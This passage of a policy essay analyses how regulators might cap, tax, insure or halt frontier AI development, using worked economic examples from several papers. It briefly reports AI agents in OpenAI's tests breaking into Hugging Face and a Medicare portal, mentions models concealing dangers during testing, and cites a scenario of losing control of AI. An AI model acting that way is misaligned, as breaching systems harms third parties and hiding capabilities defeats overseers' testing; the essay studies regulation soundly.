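How well the cap works therefore depends on the regulator's evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe drugs as "transparently learnable", because randomised trials show how safe they are as more people take them. They think AI is often opaque, since nobody knows what the next generation of models will reveal about the dangers of later ones. A regulator of an opaque technology may have to pay for its own research, because otherwise its belief, and therefore the cap, would hardly change.

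### Learning by scaling up and learning by waiting

The discussion so far has assumed that evidence comes only from further development. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds a second source, the passage of time. People learn by doing when they scale a technology up and see what happens. They learn by waiting when they keep it at the same scale while researchers study it and side effects come to light. Learning by doing may irreversibly scale up something dangerous, while learning by waiting delays the benefits.

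The two kinds of learning can depend on each other. A side effect may appear only after a technology has reached a certain scale and some time has passed. Later information can also change how people interpret older evidence. OpenAI, for example, recognised the Medicare breach in its old logs only after the attack on Hugging Face prompted it to look again. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model allows for this dependence, whereas a common mathematical simplification treats the two sources as independent.

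The rule is a speed limit, with a cap for each period that adapts as evidence arrives. The developer may raise its level only as far as the next cap. To find the caps, the regulator solves what the paper calls the direct-control problem. It chooses a level for each period, never lower than the one before, to maximise society's expected payoff over all periods, with later periods counting for less. It uses only its own evidence, including evidence it expects to receive later.

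The paper's first theorem states that this speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever else the developer learns and however much less it cares about harm than society does. As before, the guarantee cannot exceed what the regulator could achieve by steering development directly. But the proof must now cover a developer that stays below the cap because it is waiting for news, even though it is optimistic enough to continue today.

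Such waiting also benefits society. Suppose the developer receives the whole gain from a safe technology but bears only a fifth of the harm from a dangerous one, as in the first example of weak optimism, and that it stays at zero instead of going to level 2. If the technology turns out to be safe, the developer and society both forgo 2. If it turns out to be dangerous, the delay saves the developer 0.7 and society 3.6. Any delay that is worthwhile for the developer is therefore worthwhile for society too.

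This depends on the developer being at least as keen on development as society is. A developer that earned little from a technology with large public benefits might go too slowly, and a speed limit could not make it go faster.

### Why expected news lowers the first cap

Suppose there are two periods, each with the payoffs above, and the second counts for 90 percent as much as the first. There is a 50 percent chance that everyone, including the regulator, learns the truth before the second period begins. Nobody can speed this up by developing the technology further.

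With no second period, the regulator would set the cap at 3.75. But a step taken in the first period may still do harm in the second, after everyone knows it was a mistake. The chance that the technology is harmful and that this becomes known is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 0.09 after discounting. The regulator therefore stops where

0.8 − 0.2(1 + 0.8*l*) − 0.09(1 + 0.8*l*) = 0,

which gives a first cap of about 2.2.

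If the news is good or there is no news, the first-period level does not affect the second period's payoff, because the developer can then catch up. The earlier restraint is valuable only if the news is bad. Economists call this option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

| What the regulator learns before the second period | Chance | Second cap |
|---|---|---|
| The technology is safe | 40% | 20 |
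| Nothing | 50% | 3.75 |
| The technology is harmful | 10% | Development stays frozen at 2.2 |

A developer that had used only part of its first allowance would not use the rest after bad news, because it also loses from a technology it knows to be harmful.

Lowering the first cap from 3.75 to 2.2 makes society worse off by 0.19 in the first period and better off by an expected 0.47 in the second. The first cap should be lower when the chance of learning the truth is higher. It would be 2.8 if that chance were one in four, and 1.4 if learning the truth were certain.

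Raising the cap after good news matters much more than starting slowly. If the regulator kept the cap at 3.75 in both periods whatever it learned, society would expect 2.1 in total. If the regulator instead adjusted the second cap in response to the news, society would expect 8.0 with a first cap of 3.75, 8.3 with a first cap of 2.2, and 7.7 with a complete ban in the first period. The regulator can therefore make a sizeable mistake with the first cap and still do well if it sets the second one correctly.

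These totals depend on the 50% chance of learning the truth, which is optimistic for frontier AI. A regulator might instead get a series of ambiguous results, each shifting its belief by a few percentage points. The caps would then change in smaller steps, and restraint in the first period would be worth less because the regulator would be less likely to act on what it learned.

### Will the regulator keep to its own schedule?

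A developer plans around what it expects the regulator to do later, so it matters whether the regulator will still want to follow the rule then. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator has no alternative that would be at least as good for society with every possible developer and better with some. They identify three ways a rule can fail to be time-consistent.

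A developer may change its behaviour to get a better rule. For example, it might stop at level 2 despite wanting to continue, hoping the regulator will subsidise a restart. Ronald Coase described a similar problem, in which customers wait for a discount because a monopolist can't commit to a high price. Stopping early fails as a tactic under the adaptive cap because the regulator infers that the developer has learned something worrying and therefore has no reason to offer better terms.

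A regulator can also learn that its reason for choosing a rule does not apply. Suppose it imposes a heavy charge because it fears that the developer ignores harm altogether. If the developer stops much earlier than one that ignored harm would, the regulator can dismiss that fear and may want to drop the charge. A cap does not have this weakness, because even a developer that has reached the cap may be only weakly optimistic, so the regulator still has a reason to hold it there.

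Finally, the regulator may lose its reason to keep a promise as development advances. Suppose it sets a cap of 3.75 and promises a bonus of 1 for reaching it. At the start, this rule has the same worst-case guarantee as the plain cap. But if the developer learns something at level 2 that lowers its belief to 20 percent, it would expect to lose 0.6 by continuing to 3.75 without the bonus, so it would stop. With the bonus, it would expect to gain 0.4 by continuing, while society's expected loss would be 4.3. Once the developer is at level 2, the regulator would do better to cancel the bonus, so the developer can't rely on the promise.

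The paper's second theorem generalises this example. Several rules share the best guarantee against every kind of learning and every developer preference that the model allows. If the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only one of these rules that is time-consistent. The others keep the same limits but add payments that depend on where the developer stops. At some point, the regulator would want to make those payments the same wherever the developer stops, which turns the rule back into a plain speed limit. The restriction to a finite number of levels seems minor in practice, since a regulator would probably define a limited number of thresholds anyway.

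A regulator can give firms a bonus without paying them money, for example by promoting them. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a ten-year review by the legal scholar Hilary Allen, who describes financial regulators becoming "cheerleaders and sponsors" for the innovations in their test programmes. A firm with this kind of support has less reason to stop when it finds a problem.

The theorem applies only to a regulator that continues to care about society's payoff. A regulator could still give in to lobbying, or a new government with different aims could abandon the schedule. A plain cap may be easier to defend than a complicated set of payments, but that is a political judgement outside the model.

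### Using the time to reduce the harm

Waiting can also give people time to make a harmful technology safe, for example through safety research or new legal rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo model this by letting a harmful technology become safe at some rate, which may be lower if the technology has already reached a large scale. When the regulator adds this possibility to the direct-control problem, the resulting speed limit still has the best worst-case guarantee and is still the only time-consistent rule with that guarantee.

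The size of the first cap depends on whether scale makes the harm harder to fix. Suppose nobody learns anything between the two periods, but safety work has a 30 percent chance of fixing a harmful technology at any scale. The regulator's belief that the technology is safe then rises from 80 to 86 percent, and the cap rises from 3.75 to 6.4. The regulator has no reason to start below 3.75, because using the full allowance doesn't make a fix less likely.

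Now suppose the chance of a fix is 40 percent if the technology stays at level zero, and falls by four percentage points for each level the developer adds. The first cap then falls to 2.4 and the second rises to 6.5. Slower development now makes a fix more likely, so it is worth giving up some benefits to slow down.

The model takes the rate of repair as given. A speed limit doesn't make anyone do the safety work, and if nobody does it, waiting only provides information.

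### Should adoption be slow or fast?

Other economists disagree about whether the prospect of learning is a reason for delay. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Acemoglu and Lensman, models an economy in which sectors can adopt a new technology while society learns about its risks. In the model, adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. If the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technological growth calls for slower adoption. Adoption is inefficient if firms do not bear all the damage they cause. A rule that treats all sectors alike helps, but is generally not enough to make adoption efficient.

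Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn. If they learn from real-world use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals harms sooner. The argument is stronger if adoption can be reversed. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without deployment.

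Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model does not depend on what firms or regulators do, so society can wait for it. In Gans's model, by contrast, people learn only if someone adopts the technology, so they would learn nothing under a ban.

The two-period example illustrates both views. In the first row of the table below, the chance of learning the truth is 50% whatever the developer does. In the second row, each level reached in the first period adds ten percentage points to that chance. "Reversible" means that the regulator can undo all development at no cost before the second period, but can't undo any harm that happened in the first.

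| How the truth comes out | First cap if development is irreversible | First cap if it is reversible |
|---|---|---|
| With time | 2.2 | 3.75 |
| With use | 5.8 | 10 |

Without any learning, the cap would be 3.75. It should be higher if evidence comes from using the technology, but the same or lower if evidence arrives simply as time passes. Raising the cap from 3.75 to 5.8 reduces society's expected first-period payoff from 1.1 to 0.8, but increases the chance of learning the truth from 38 to 58 percent. If development is reversible, society should even accept an expected first-period loss of 2 to learn the truth for certain.

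Reversibility raises the cap in both rows, but whether the prospect of learning is a reason to speed up depends on where the information comes from. Frontier AI involves both sources. Researchers can study an existing model for months without making a larger one, but some problems appear only when many people use a model or when it works on longer tasks.

The case for learning from use is weaker for catastrophic harms than for the harms in Economic Policy's summary. A school can try an AI tutor and stop if pupils learn less. If the harm is a pandemic, the first clear evidence could be the pandemic itself, and years without one might only make a developer more optimistic. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote computer scientists who expect safety tests of sufficiently capable planning agents to be "either dangerous or uninformative". The second row depends on early use revealing the truth while the damage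 is still limited, which would not happen with such an agent.

Acemoglu was among more than 1,000 researchers and executives who signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, according to Business & Finance. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the call seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from continued scaling. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. People learned from that too, but some of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take the risk.

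### Which steps can a developer take back?

Koh and Sanguanmoo treat all technological progress as irreversible, but some steps in building and releasing an AI model are easier to reverse than others. Publishing a model's weights is the hardest to reverse, because anyone can copy them and the developer can't recall the copies or force their owners to install new safeguards. Koh and Sanguanmoo mention the release of weights as a way a technology can become locked in.

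Hosted deployment, where customers use a model that runs on the developer's computers, is easier to reverse because the developer can cut off access. If the truth comes out with time and the regulator can undo four fifths of the development after bad news, the first cap would be 3.6, almost as high as with full reversibility. But cutting off access does not undo a completed cyberattack or erase instructions a user has saved. Cutting off access also becomes harder as more businesses depend on the model. Koh and Sanguanmoo list habits and networks of users among the other causes of lock-in.

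Development is only partly reversible. A company can delete a model or leave it unused, but its staff still know how to build another one. Development can also do harm before any release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were running in OpenAI's own tests, so a limit on public deployment alone would not have covered them.

These differences suggest separate caps. A regulator could let hosted use expand while it learned from the results, and keep a much lower cap on releasing weights until it was more confident. It would also need a cap on internal development, because a model can be dangerous before it has any customers.

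The theory only partly supports separate limits. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their cap to technologies with several dimensions, but they state that result for a regulator that does not learn. A regulator that moved several caps as evidence arrived would have to consider how the caps affect each other. For example, what it learned from hosted use might help it judge the danger of releasing the weights, while a release could make its limits on hosted use pointless.

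### How verifiable reports move the cap

If the regulator can check a developer's report, the report becomes evidence that can change an adaptive cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo come close to saying this. They want regulators of transparently learnable technologies to close the gap between what they know and what firms know, for example by enforcing the reporting of clinical trials. They also note that firms in financial test programmes must produce evidence of consumer benefits before the regulator relaxes their limits. But they don't model a developer that chooses which results to report, so applying the idea to frontier AI is an inference from their work.

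Suppose only the developer might learn the truth in the two-period example. The regulator then has no reason to start below 3.75 or to raise the cap later. The developer uses its full allowance in the first period, so it is too late to undo anything if it later finds that the technology is harmful, and the cap keeps it from going further if it finds that the technology is safe. The expected value to society over the two periods is 2.1, compared with 8.3 if the regulator learns the truth too.

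The regulator also has to see the bad results. Suppose a developer runs a test before any development. Two times in three the result is good and leaves the developer's belief at 95 percent. Otherwise the result is bad and leaves it at 50 percent. If the regulator can check every result, it sets the cap at 20 after a good one and at zero after a bad one.

| What the regulator sees | Cap after a good result | Cap after a bad result | Society expects |
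|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1.1 |
| Good results only, with no conclusion drawn from silence | 20 | 3.75 | 5.7 |
| Every result | 20 | 0 | 6.7 |

Here, a developer that bears a fifth of the harm would still go to 3.75 after a bad result, so it has a reason to hide it. If the regulator knows that the developer has run the test, it can treat silence as bad news. If the regulator doesn't know, silence may also mean that the developer hasn't tested, which is the problem Dye identified.

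A low starting cap also gives the developer a reason to test. In the earlier example of a duty to disclose, the developer avoided an evaluation because it could release the model without one. Here, it can't go beyond 3.75 without evidence. It expects a payoff of 2.6 without the test and 11.5 with it, even if it must report the result, so it would pay up to 8.9 for the test.

The same incentive could make the developer look for a test that its model will pass. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), which recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies, warns that operators may circumvent rules. A developer could run ten small tests and submit only the three most favourable results, all of them genuine. A regulator that accepted these as a fair sample would raise the cap too far. To prevent this, the regulator would have to choose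 the tests itself, or at least require the developer to register them in advance.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee does not cover this mistake. It holds whatever else the developer knows, but it assumes that the regulator interprets its own evidence correctly.

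## Could staged testing, taxes or liability replace a limit?

A cap holds back every developer that reaches it, including those whose technology is safe. A government could instead let developers go as far as they like and make them pay for the harm they cause, through taxes or the courts. Economists call a tax equal to the harm done to others a corrective or Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. In principle, it gives a developer reason to stop when going further would do society more harm than good.

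### Taxing the harm of an optimistic developer

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) ask in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* whether such taxes work when developers are more optimistic than society about the dangers. In their model, the two sides disagree honestly, and neither changes its mind on hearing the other's view. In the first period, the developer releases its AI system to everyone or tests it on a limited number of customers. A larger test is more likely to reveal something about the harm. In the second period, the developer sells to everyone or withdraws the system.

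Suppose 100 customers each value the system at 10 per period and pay that price. If the system is harmful, each customer's use does 25 worth of harm to other people per period. Society thinks the system is 50 percent likely to be harmful, and the developer thinks it is 10 percent likely. A test on *m* customers produces a result with probability √(*m*/100), and the result is right 80 percent of the time. Both periods count equally, and society's payoff includes the developer's revenue.

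Society expects to lose 2.5 on each sale in the first period, because the expected harm is 12.5. A test can still be worthwhile. After a good result, society thinks the chance of harm is 20 percent and expects to gain 5 per sale. After a bad result, it thinks the chance is 80 percent and expects to lose 10 per sale, so it wants the system withdrawn. Its expected payoff from a test is therefore

−2.5*m* + √(*m*/100) × 0.5 × 500,

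which is highest, at 62.5, when the test has 25 customers.

A tax on actual damage fails in both periods. The developer expects to pay only 2.5 per sale, so it skips the small test and sells to all 100 customers. If the result is bad, its estimate of the chance of harm rises only to 31 percent. It then expects to pay 7.7 per sale, which is still less than the price, so it keeps selling. If the developer shared society's belief, the same tax would lead it to test on 25 customers.

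The regulator could instead charge the developer for the damage society expects from each sale. The charge would be 12.5 per sale in the first period. In the second period, it would be 5 after a good test result, 20 after a bad one and 12.5 if the test revealed nothing. The developer then makes the right decision in the second period, but it tests on too many customers. It thinks a good result is 74 percent likely, while society thinks it is 50 percent likely, so the developer expects more from testing and tests on 55 customers.

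A surcharge on testing would fix this if the regulator knew what the developer believed. But optimists would pay a higher surcharge, so they have a reason to feign pessimism. In the example, an honest developer would test on 25 customers and expect a payoff of 63. If it claimed to share society's belief, it would avoid the surcharge, test on 55 customers and expect 137. A uniform tax doesn't work either. A first-period tax of 13.7 would make this developer choose the right test, but a developer that really shared society's belief would test on only 11 customers.

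### A test release followed by a decision

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule that does not depend on the developer's beliefs. The regulator first decides whether society would want an immediate release. If not, it allows a test of limited size, then approves or withdraws the system based on the result. In the example, the regulator would allow 25 test customers and approve full release only after a good result. Every developer at least as optimistic as society wants a test at least that large, so they all choose the maximum allowed.

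| Rule | First-period customers | After a bad result | Society expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on actual damage | 100 | The developer keeps selling | −500 |
| Tax on expected damage | 55 | The developer withdraws | 48 |
| Two-stage rule | 25 | The regulator orders withdrawal | 62.5 |

The rule also works if customers overlook harm to themselves, for example if relying on a chatbot weakens their memory. Such customers pay too much for the system, which widens the gap between what the developer and society want. But the regulator can account for this harm when it sets the size of the test.

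The result still holds after a revision of the model. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) assumed that the developer suffers as much from the harm as one household does. The May 2026 version, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, also covers developers that suffer none of it. It cites Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real case of a developer limiting a release to learn about risks. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, also prefers small experiments to a pause, because they can reveal harms while people can still limit the damage.

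The two-stage rule is an adaptive cap, so it doesn't replace a limit. It allows 25 customers at first, and then either 100 or zero. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax could achieve the same outcome if it took all the revenue of any developer that chose the wrong test size, but such a tax would in effect be a limit.

The rule also depends on conditions that frontier AI may not meet. The first is that everyone sees the test result. Otherwise, the developer in the example could gain by inventing a good result, though not by hiding a bad one, because the regulator approves the system only after a good result. If the regulator believed every claim of a good result, society's expected loss would be 312.5. If it ignored them all, the test would be useless and the regulator's best option would be a ban.

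The rule also assumes that the first release can be undone. If a release is permanent, Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator should simply allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest, including the one in the example. If the test customers keep the system for good but the regulator can still refuse further sales, a test would be worthwhile only if it was much smaller, with about five customers.

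A small test is safe in this model because harm grows in proportion to the number of users. But for some dangerous capabilities, one user may be enough to cause great harm. If a system can help someone make a biological weapon, restricting it to 25 customers provides little protection unless the developer chooses and monitors them carefully.

Koh and Sanguanmoo study the harder case, in which the developer learns privately and nobody can undo development. The regulator then can't base its second decision on a shared result, so it has to set its limit using its own evidence. The two papers also explain the developer's optimism differently. Guerreiro and colleagues treat it as a difference of opinion, from which the regulator learns nothing about the technology. If the optimism instead reflects better evidence, the two-stage rule may block a system that the developer rightly considers safe.

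### Liability when the developer cannot pay

Liability resembles a tax on actual damage, except that victims have to sue. Koh and Sanguanmoo, who cite a proposal by Gans for AI liability rules, accept that liability would reduce the gap between what the developer wants and what society wants. But they consider it inadequate, pointing to finance, where limited liability has encouraged managers to take excessive risks.

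Bankruptcy matters even if the developer isn't too optimistic. Suppose the developer in the tax example shares society's belief but cannot pay more than its revenue of 10 per sale. Under liability, it expects to pay 5 per sale, or 8 after a bad result, so it sells to everyone in both periods. A tax on expected damage also works less well. The first-period charge falls from 12.5 to 10, which the developer's revenue covers, so it tests on all 100 customers. Society's expected payoff is then zero, the same as under a ban. The two-stage rule still gives an expected payoff of 62.5 because it doesn't require the developer to pay anything.

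In an appendix to the 2024 version of their paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo work out how far capped liability can help. They assume that the developer and society gain equally from a safe technology, but that society loses more than the developer from a harmful one. The developer must pay the difference, up to a maximum *M*. Suppose a harmful technology at level *l* costs society *l* + 0.4*l*² and the developer *l* + 0.1*l*². The difference is 0.3*l*², so liability aligns their payoffs up to the level √(*M*/0.3), which is about 5.8 if *M* is 10.

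Capped liability can match the two sides' incentives well beyond the level where society wants development to stop and still fail to stop the developer there. Suppose both sides are 80 percent sure that the technology is safe, in which case society would want to stop at 3.75. Once the penalty reaches its maximum, further development doesn't increase it. The developer expects a payoff of 1.1 if it stops at 3.75 and 2.5 if it continues to 15, so it continues. At 15, society expects to lose 9 before any compensation. The maximum penalty would have to be about 17 to make the developer stop at 3.75. The regulator could solve this problem by limiting development to 3.75 alongside liability.

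Liability also deters less if the harm takes a long time to appear. A developer that values money 10 percent less for each year of delay treats a $1 billion payment due in ten years like $349 million today. Its managers may care even less if they expect to have left by then. Guerreiro and colleagues also note that victims may struggle to measure the harm or trace it to a particular developer. If victims could prove only one case in four, courts would have to award four times the damage to deter developers as much, and the developer would go bankrupt sooner.

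Chen and Hua (2026), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, find that liability can work well for ordinary AI accidents. In their model, making firms pay more than the harm they cause can raise welfare by discouraging them from giving AI products too much autonomy, even if it also reduces research. But when firms can do research specifically to reduce extreme risks, liability cannot achieve the best outcome, and regulation that limits those risks can do better.

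### Could compulsory insurance fill the gap?

A regulator could require a developer to buy insurance before release, so that victims receive compensation even if the developer goes bankrupt. The premium would also reflect the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of the developer's optimistic one. In the tax example, an insurer that shared society's belief would charge at least 12.5 per sale in the first period. Like the tax on expected damage, this premium would prevent an immediate full release, but the developer would still test the model on 55 customers.

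The insurer faces the same lack of information as the regulator. Unless it can see developers' test results or inspect their models, it has to charge safe and dangerous developers the same premium. Its funds are also limited, so it may refuse to cover a disaster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Guerreiro and colleagues mention that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from corporate liability policies. Requiring developers to buy cover that nobody sells would amount to a ban. Requiring only the cover that insurers were willing to sell would leave the largest losses uninsured.

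### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

Governments often combine these tools. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a firm that pays for research before launching a product and continues to learn about it afterwards. The paper compares liability with a regulator that can only order withdrawal and with one that must also approve the launch. Without any of these, the firm in the model launches immediately and never withdraws.

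The best combination depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm. If they gain nothing, full liability gives the firm exactly the right incentives. Suppose a good product gives the firm 10 and others 20, while a bad one causes a total loss of 60. Leaving aside the value of further learning, selling the product benefits society on average if it is more than 67 percent likely to be good. A firm that bears the whole loss will sell only if that probability is above 86 percent, so it withdraws the product too early. Reducing the firm's loss to 20 lowers its threshold to 67 percent, but its gain and loss are then each only a third of society's. A trial that costs 5 and is worth 12 to society is worth only 4 to the firm, so the firm skips it.

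Henry and colleagues conclude that if the benefits to others are large, the regulator should approve products leniently and the law should shield approved products from liability. If these benefits are small, the regulator should set the ideal standards for approval and withdrawal, and liability should discourage excessive research. The US Supreme Court has accepted that approval protects firms from lawsuits over medical devices (*Riegel v. Medtronic*, 2008), but not over drugs (*Wyeth v. Levine*, 2009).

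A frontier model that helps defenders repair software could have large benefits for others, which would favour a liability shield like the one in Ball's certification proposal. But Henry and colleagues assume in their analysis that everyone sees the evidence about the product. An AI developer could hide a bad result, win approval and then be protected by the shield. A safer version would withdraw the protection from any developer that had concealed relevant evidence.

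Withdrawing a product can also disrupt customers who depend on it. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies when a regulator should promise not to review an activity again after approving it. Such a promise would be hard to defend for frontier AI if the developer might still be hiding evidence of danger.

### When does a limit beat a charge?

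As Guerreiro and colleagues explain, Martin Weitzman found in 1974 that a planner who doesn't know firms' costs should set a quantity rather than a price when marginal costs are flatter than marginal benefits. In that case, a small mistake in the price causes a large mistake in the quantity. For AI, the cost of a limit is the profit the developer gives up, and the benefit is the harm avoided.

Suppose a developer at level *l* would make a profit of 20 − *l*, give or take 2, from one more level of development, and only the developer knows the exact figure. At level 10, one more level causes harm of 10 to others. The regulator can either cap development at level 10 or charge the developer 10 per level. The table compares a case where the harm from an extra level rises by 3 with each level and one where it rises by only 1/3.

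| | Harm rises steeply | Harm rises gently |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal level | 9.5 or 10.5 | 8.5 or 11.5 |
| Level under the cap | 10 | 10 |
| Level under the charge | 8 or 12 | 8 or 12 |
| Society's average loss under the cap, compared with the ideal | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Society's average loss under the charge, compared with the ideal | 4.5 | 0.17 |

A charge lets the developer use what it knows about its own profits, which is valuable if overshooting does little extra harm, as may be the case for a model that produces spam. A cap is better if harm rises sharply, as with a model that could enable mass-casualty attacks. The regulator needs some idea of where that rise begins, since a cap set far beyond that point would not prevent the harm.

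Weitzman's argument concerns hidden costs, whereas taxes fail in Guerreiro and colleagues' model because of hidden beliefs. A frontier developer may have both. Taxes do better in some other models. Guerreiro and colleagues cite later work by Gans in which taxes set in advance achieve the best outcome even though the harms of different technologies are uncertain. They attribute their different result to the developer's private beliefs.

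### The case for relying on the courts

If liability worked perfectly, it would have a major advantage over a cap. In the first example of weak optimism, courts could make the developer pay the additional 80 that a harmful technology costs others. The developer would then continue only when society would want it to, whatever it had learned and even if no one else could see the evidence. Society's expected payoff would be 3.6 with the sharp test and zero with the blunt test or no test, so society would never do worse than under a ban.

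Relying on courts also avoids having to build a regulator that understands frontier models. Guerreiro and colleagues describe the US approach as mainly applying existing law, including tort law, consumer protection and sector-specific rules, after harm occurs. Courts can then judge what happened instead of relying on forecasts, and dominant firms have no licensing agency to influence. Liability can change what firms do. Henry and colleagues cite evidence that it led firms to withdraw a drug and several vaccines in the 1980s and 1990s.

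The vaccines also show that liability can drive useful products off the market. Gans cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability.

For frontier AI, the more serious objection is that the developer may not expect to pay. If it could pay only 15 of the additional 80, it would continue whenever it was more than 78 percent sure of safety. A developer that had learned nothing and was still 80 percent sure would go ahead, at an expected loss to society of 12. The developer might also be too optimistic, and then even unlimited liability would not stop it. Guerreiro and colleagues find liability most suitable when developers know much more than regulators but largely agree with them about the risks. Frontier developers do know much more, but estimates of catastrophic risk differ too widely to count as agreement.

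Lawsuits also depend on victims finding out who harmed them. Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI itself. A company that expected to pay heavy damages would have had more reason to stay silent, so relying more on liability could make reporting rules harder to enforce.

Courts could still handle harm that victims can trace to a developer and the developer can afford to pay for, while a cap covers disasters too large for victims to trace or developers to pay for. Liability would also be useful below the cap. A developer that privately discovers a danger at level 2 may still want to continue to a cap of 3.75, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to stop at level 2.

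## When is a mandatory halt warranted?

A halt is a cap set at the level the developer has already reached. The regulator should order one when its own evidence indicates that the expected harm to society from any further step would outweigh the benefits, including the value of what would be learned. This test follows from Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive cap, which stays fixed whenever the regulator would not develop the technology further itself.

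As before, society gains *l* from developing a technology to level *l* if it is safe, and loses *l* + 0.4*l*² if it is harmful. Suppose the developer is at level 3 and the regulator's belief that the technology is safe has dropped to 75 percent. Society's expected gain is 0.6 if development stops there and 0.4 if it continues to level 4. The regulator should order a halt if going further would teach it nothing.

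Now suppose that level 4 would produce a public result that raises the regulator's belief to 95 percent two times in three and lowers it to 35 percent otherwise. After good news, development can continue to the maximum of 20, so the step's expected value to society is 4.9. A halt would be a mistake, even though the step by itself does more harm than good.

The regulator should also ask whether it could learn the same news without the step. If research on the existing technology would reveal it at level 3, society would expect 5.6, because less development would be in place if the news was bad. A temporary halt is then better than the step, as long as the delay lowers that figure by less than 0.7. A lasting halt makes sense only if no news that is likely to arrive would change the decision to halt.

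### Where compulsion changes the outcome

A mandatory halt is unnecessary if the developer already wants to stop. Suppose a harmful technology costs the developer only *l* + 0.1*l*², as in the example of capped liability, and ignore anything people might learn later. At level 3, slightly more development is worth *p* − 3.4(1 − *p*) per unit to society and *p* − 1.6(1 − *p*) to the developer, where *p* is the belief that the technology is safe. Stopping is better for society once *p* falls below 77 percent, but the developer wants to continue until it falls below 62 percent.

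Compulsion changes the outcome only between these two beliefs, which is the zone of weak optimism. Above 77 percent, a halt would make society worse off. Below 62 percent, the developer stops anyway. The zone moves up as the technology advances:

| Level reached | Society wants to stop below | The developer stops by itself below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 55% |
| 3 | 77% | 62% |
| 10 | 90% | 75% |

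A belief of 85 percent is high enough to continue at level 3 but low enough to require a halt at level 10. A regulator may therefore have to order a halt even when there has been no bad news, because the technology has advanced faster than the regulator's confidence in it.

### When the developer is more worried than the regulator

Suppose a private test at level 3 has lowered the developer's belief to 70 percent, while the regulator still holds 80 percent. On the regulator's evidence, the cap should be 3.75, so it has no reason to order a halt, and the developer continues to 3.75. If society knew what the developer knows, it would want to stop at 3, so it loses 0.3 from the extra development. Without a cap, the developer would continue to 6.7 and society would lose 2.8. The cap limits the damage from a danger the regulator doesn't know about, but can't prevent all of it.

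Automatically ordering a halt whenever a developer admits to a belief below 77 percent would not help, because it would discourage the reports that matter most. A developer at 70 percent would lose 0.15 by admitting it and so would stay silent, while a developer at 50 percent would stop anyway. The rule could also discourage staff from writing down their worries. If the regulator accepted warnings from anyone, competitors could use them to halt each other.

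Verifiable reports make a halt possible, but they are more valuable if they can also raise the cap. Suppose the developer's belief is equally likely to be 70 or 90 percent, which averages to the regulator's 80. If the regulator can check the evidence and uses it only to stop the worried developer at level 3, society's expected payoff rises by 0.15. If it also lets the confident developer continue to level 10, the payoff rises by 0.93. Letting evidence raise the cap also gives confident developers a reason to show it.

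### What has to be true for a halt to help?

The zone of weak optimism exists only because the harm is severe and falls mostly on others. If a harmful technology caused society and the developer a loss of *l* each, both would stop at 50 percent, so no mandate would be needed. Irreversibility also matters, because if the regulator could undo all development without loss after bad news, taking the informative step to level 4 would be as good as waiting for the same result at level 3.

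Competition can widen the gap between what the developer wants and what society wants. If stopping at level 3 also means losing business worth 0.5 to rivals for each level not taken, the developer continues at any belief above 42 percent, instead of 62 percent. A mandatory halt that binds every competitor removes part of this pressure, which is one reason a developer might welcome it even if it would never halt alone.

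A mandatory halt is warranted only if the delay also brings information or better safeguards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models what a developer could do with extra time between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. In the model, at full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. To keep the monthly risk near 1 percent, safety research would have to make the final AI 57 times less dangerous. If the developer put all its computing power into safety research, each halving of the danger would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take about 17 months.

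In Gan's scenario, the developer has at most 30 months for development before a rival threatens to overtake it. If safety research were only half as productive as assumed, the reduction would take about 34 months and the developer could not meet both limits. The scenario uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts advanced AI, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

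What the developer does during the halt therefore matters as much as the halt's length. Under one policy that Gan studies, the developer devotes all its computing power to safety research for a period, then follows the original development path. If safety research is just productive enough for this policy to meet both limits, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. If the developer instead uses all its computing power to serve customers during the halt, none is left for safety research.

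Finally, the regulator needs evidence it can check, in time to act on it. A working attack on a browser, such as Astra's, is good evidence because a government agency can repeat it. Even a sincere statement from a developer that it cannot rule out a danger is harder to use as grounds for a legal order. Dangers that a model can conceal during testing are even harder to act on, and the regulator might not discover them in time to order a halt.

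### Halting training, internal use or release

A government could halt the training of stronger models, the developer's own use of a model, or the model's release to customers, and each halt would stop a different danger.

| Activity halted | What the halt prevents | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Unknown capabilities of stronger models | Use of every existing model |
| Internal use | Accidents caused by agents inside the company; research speeded up by the model | Existing products; training without the model's help |
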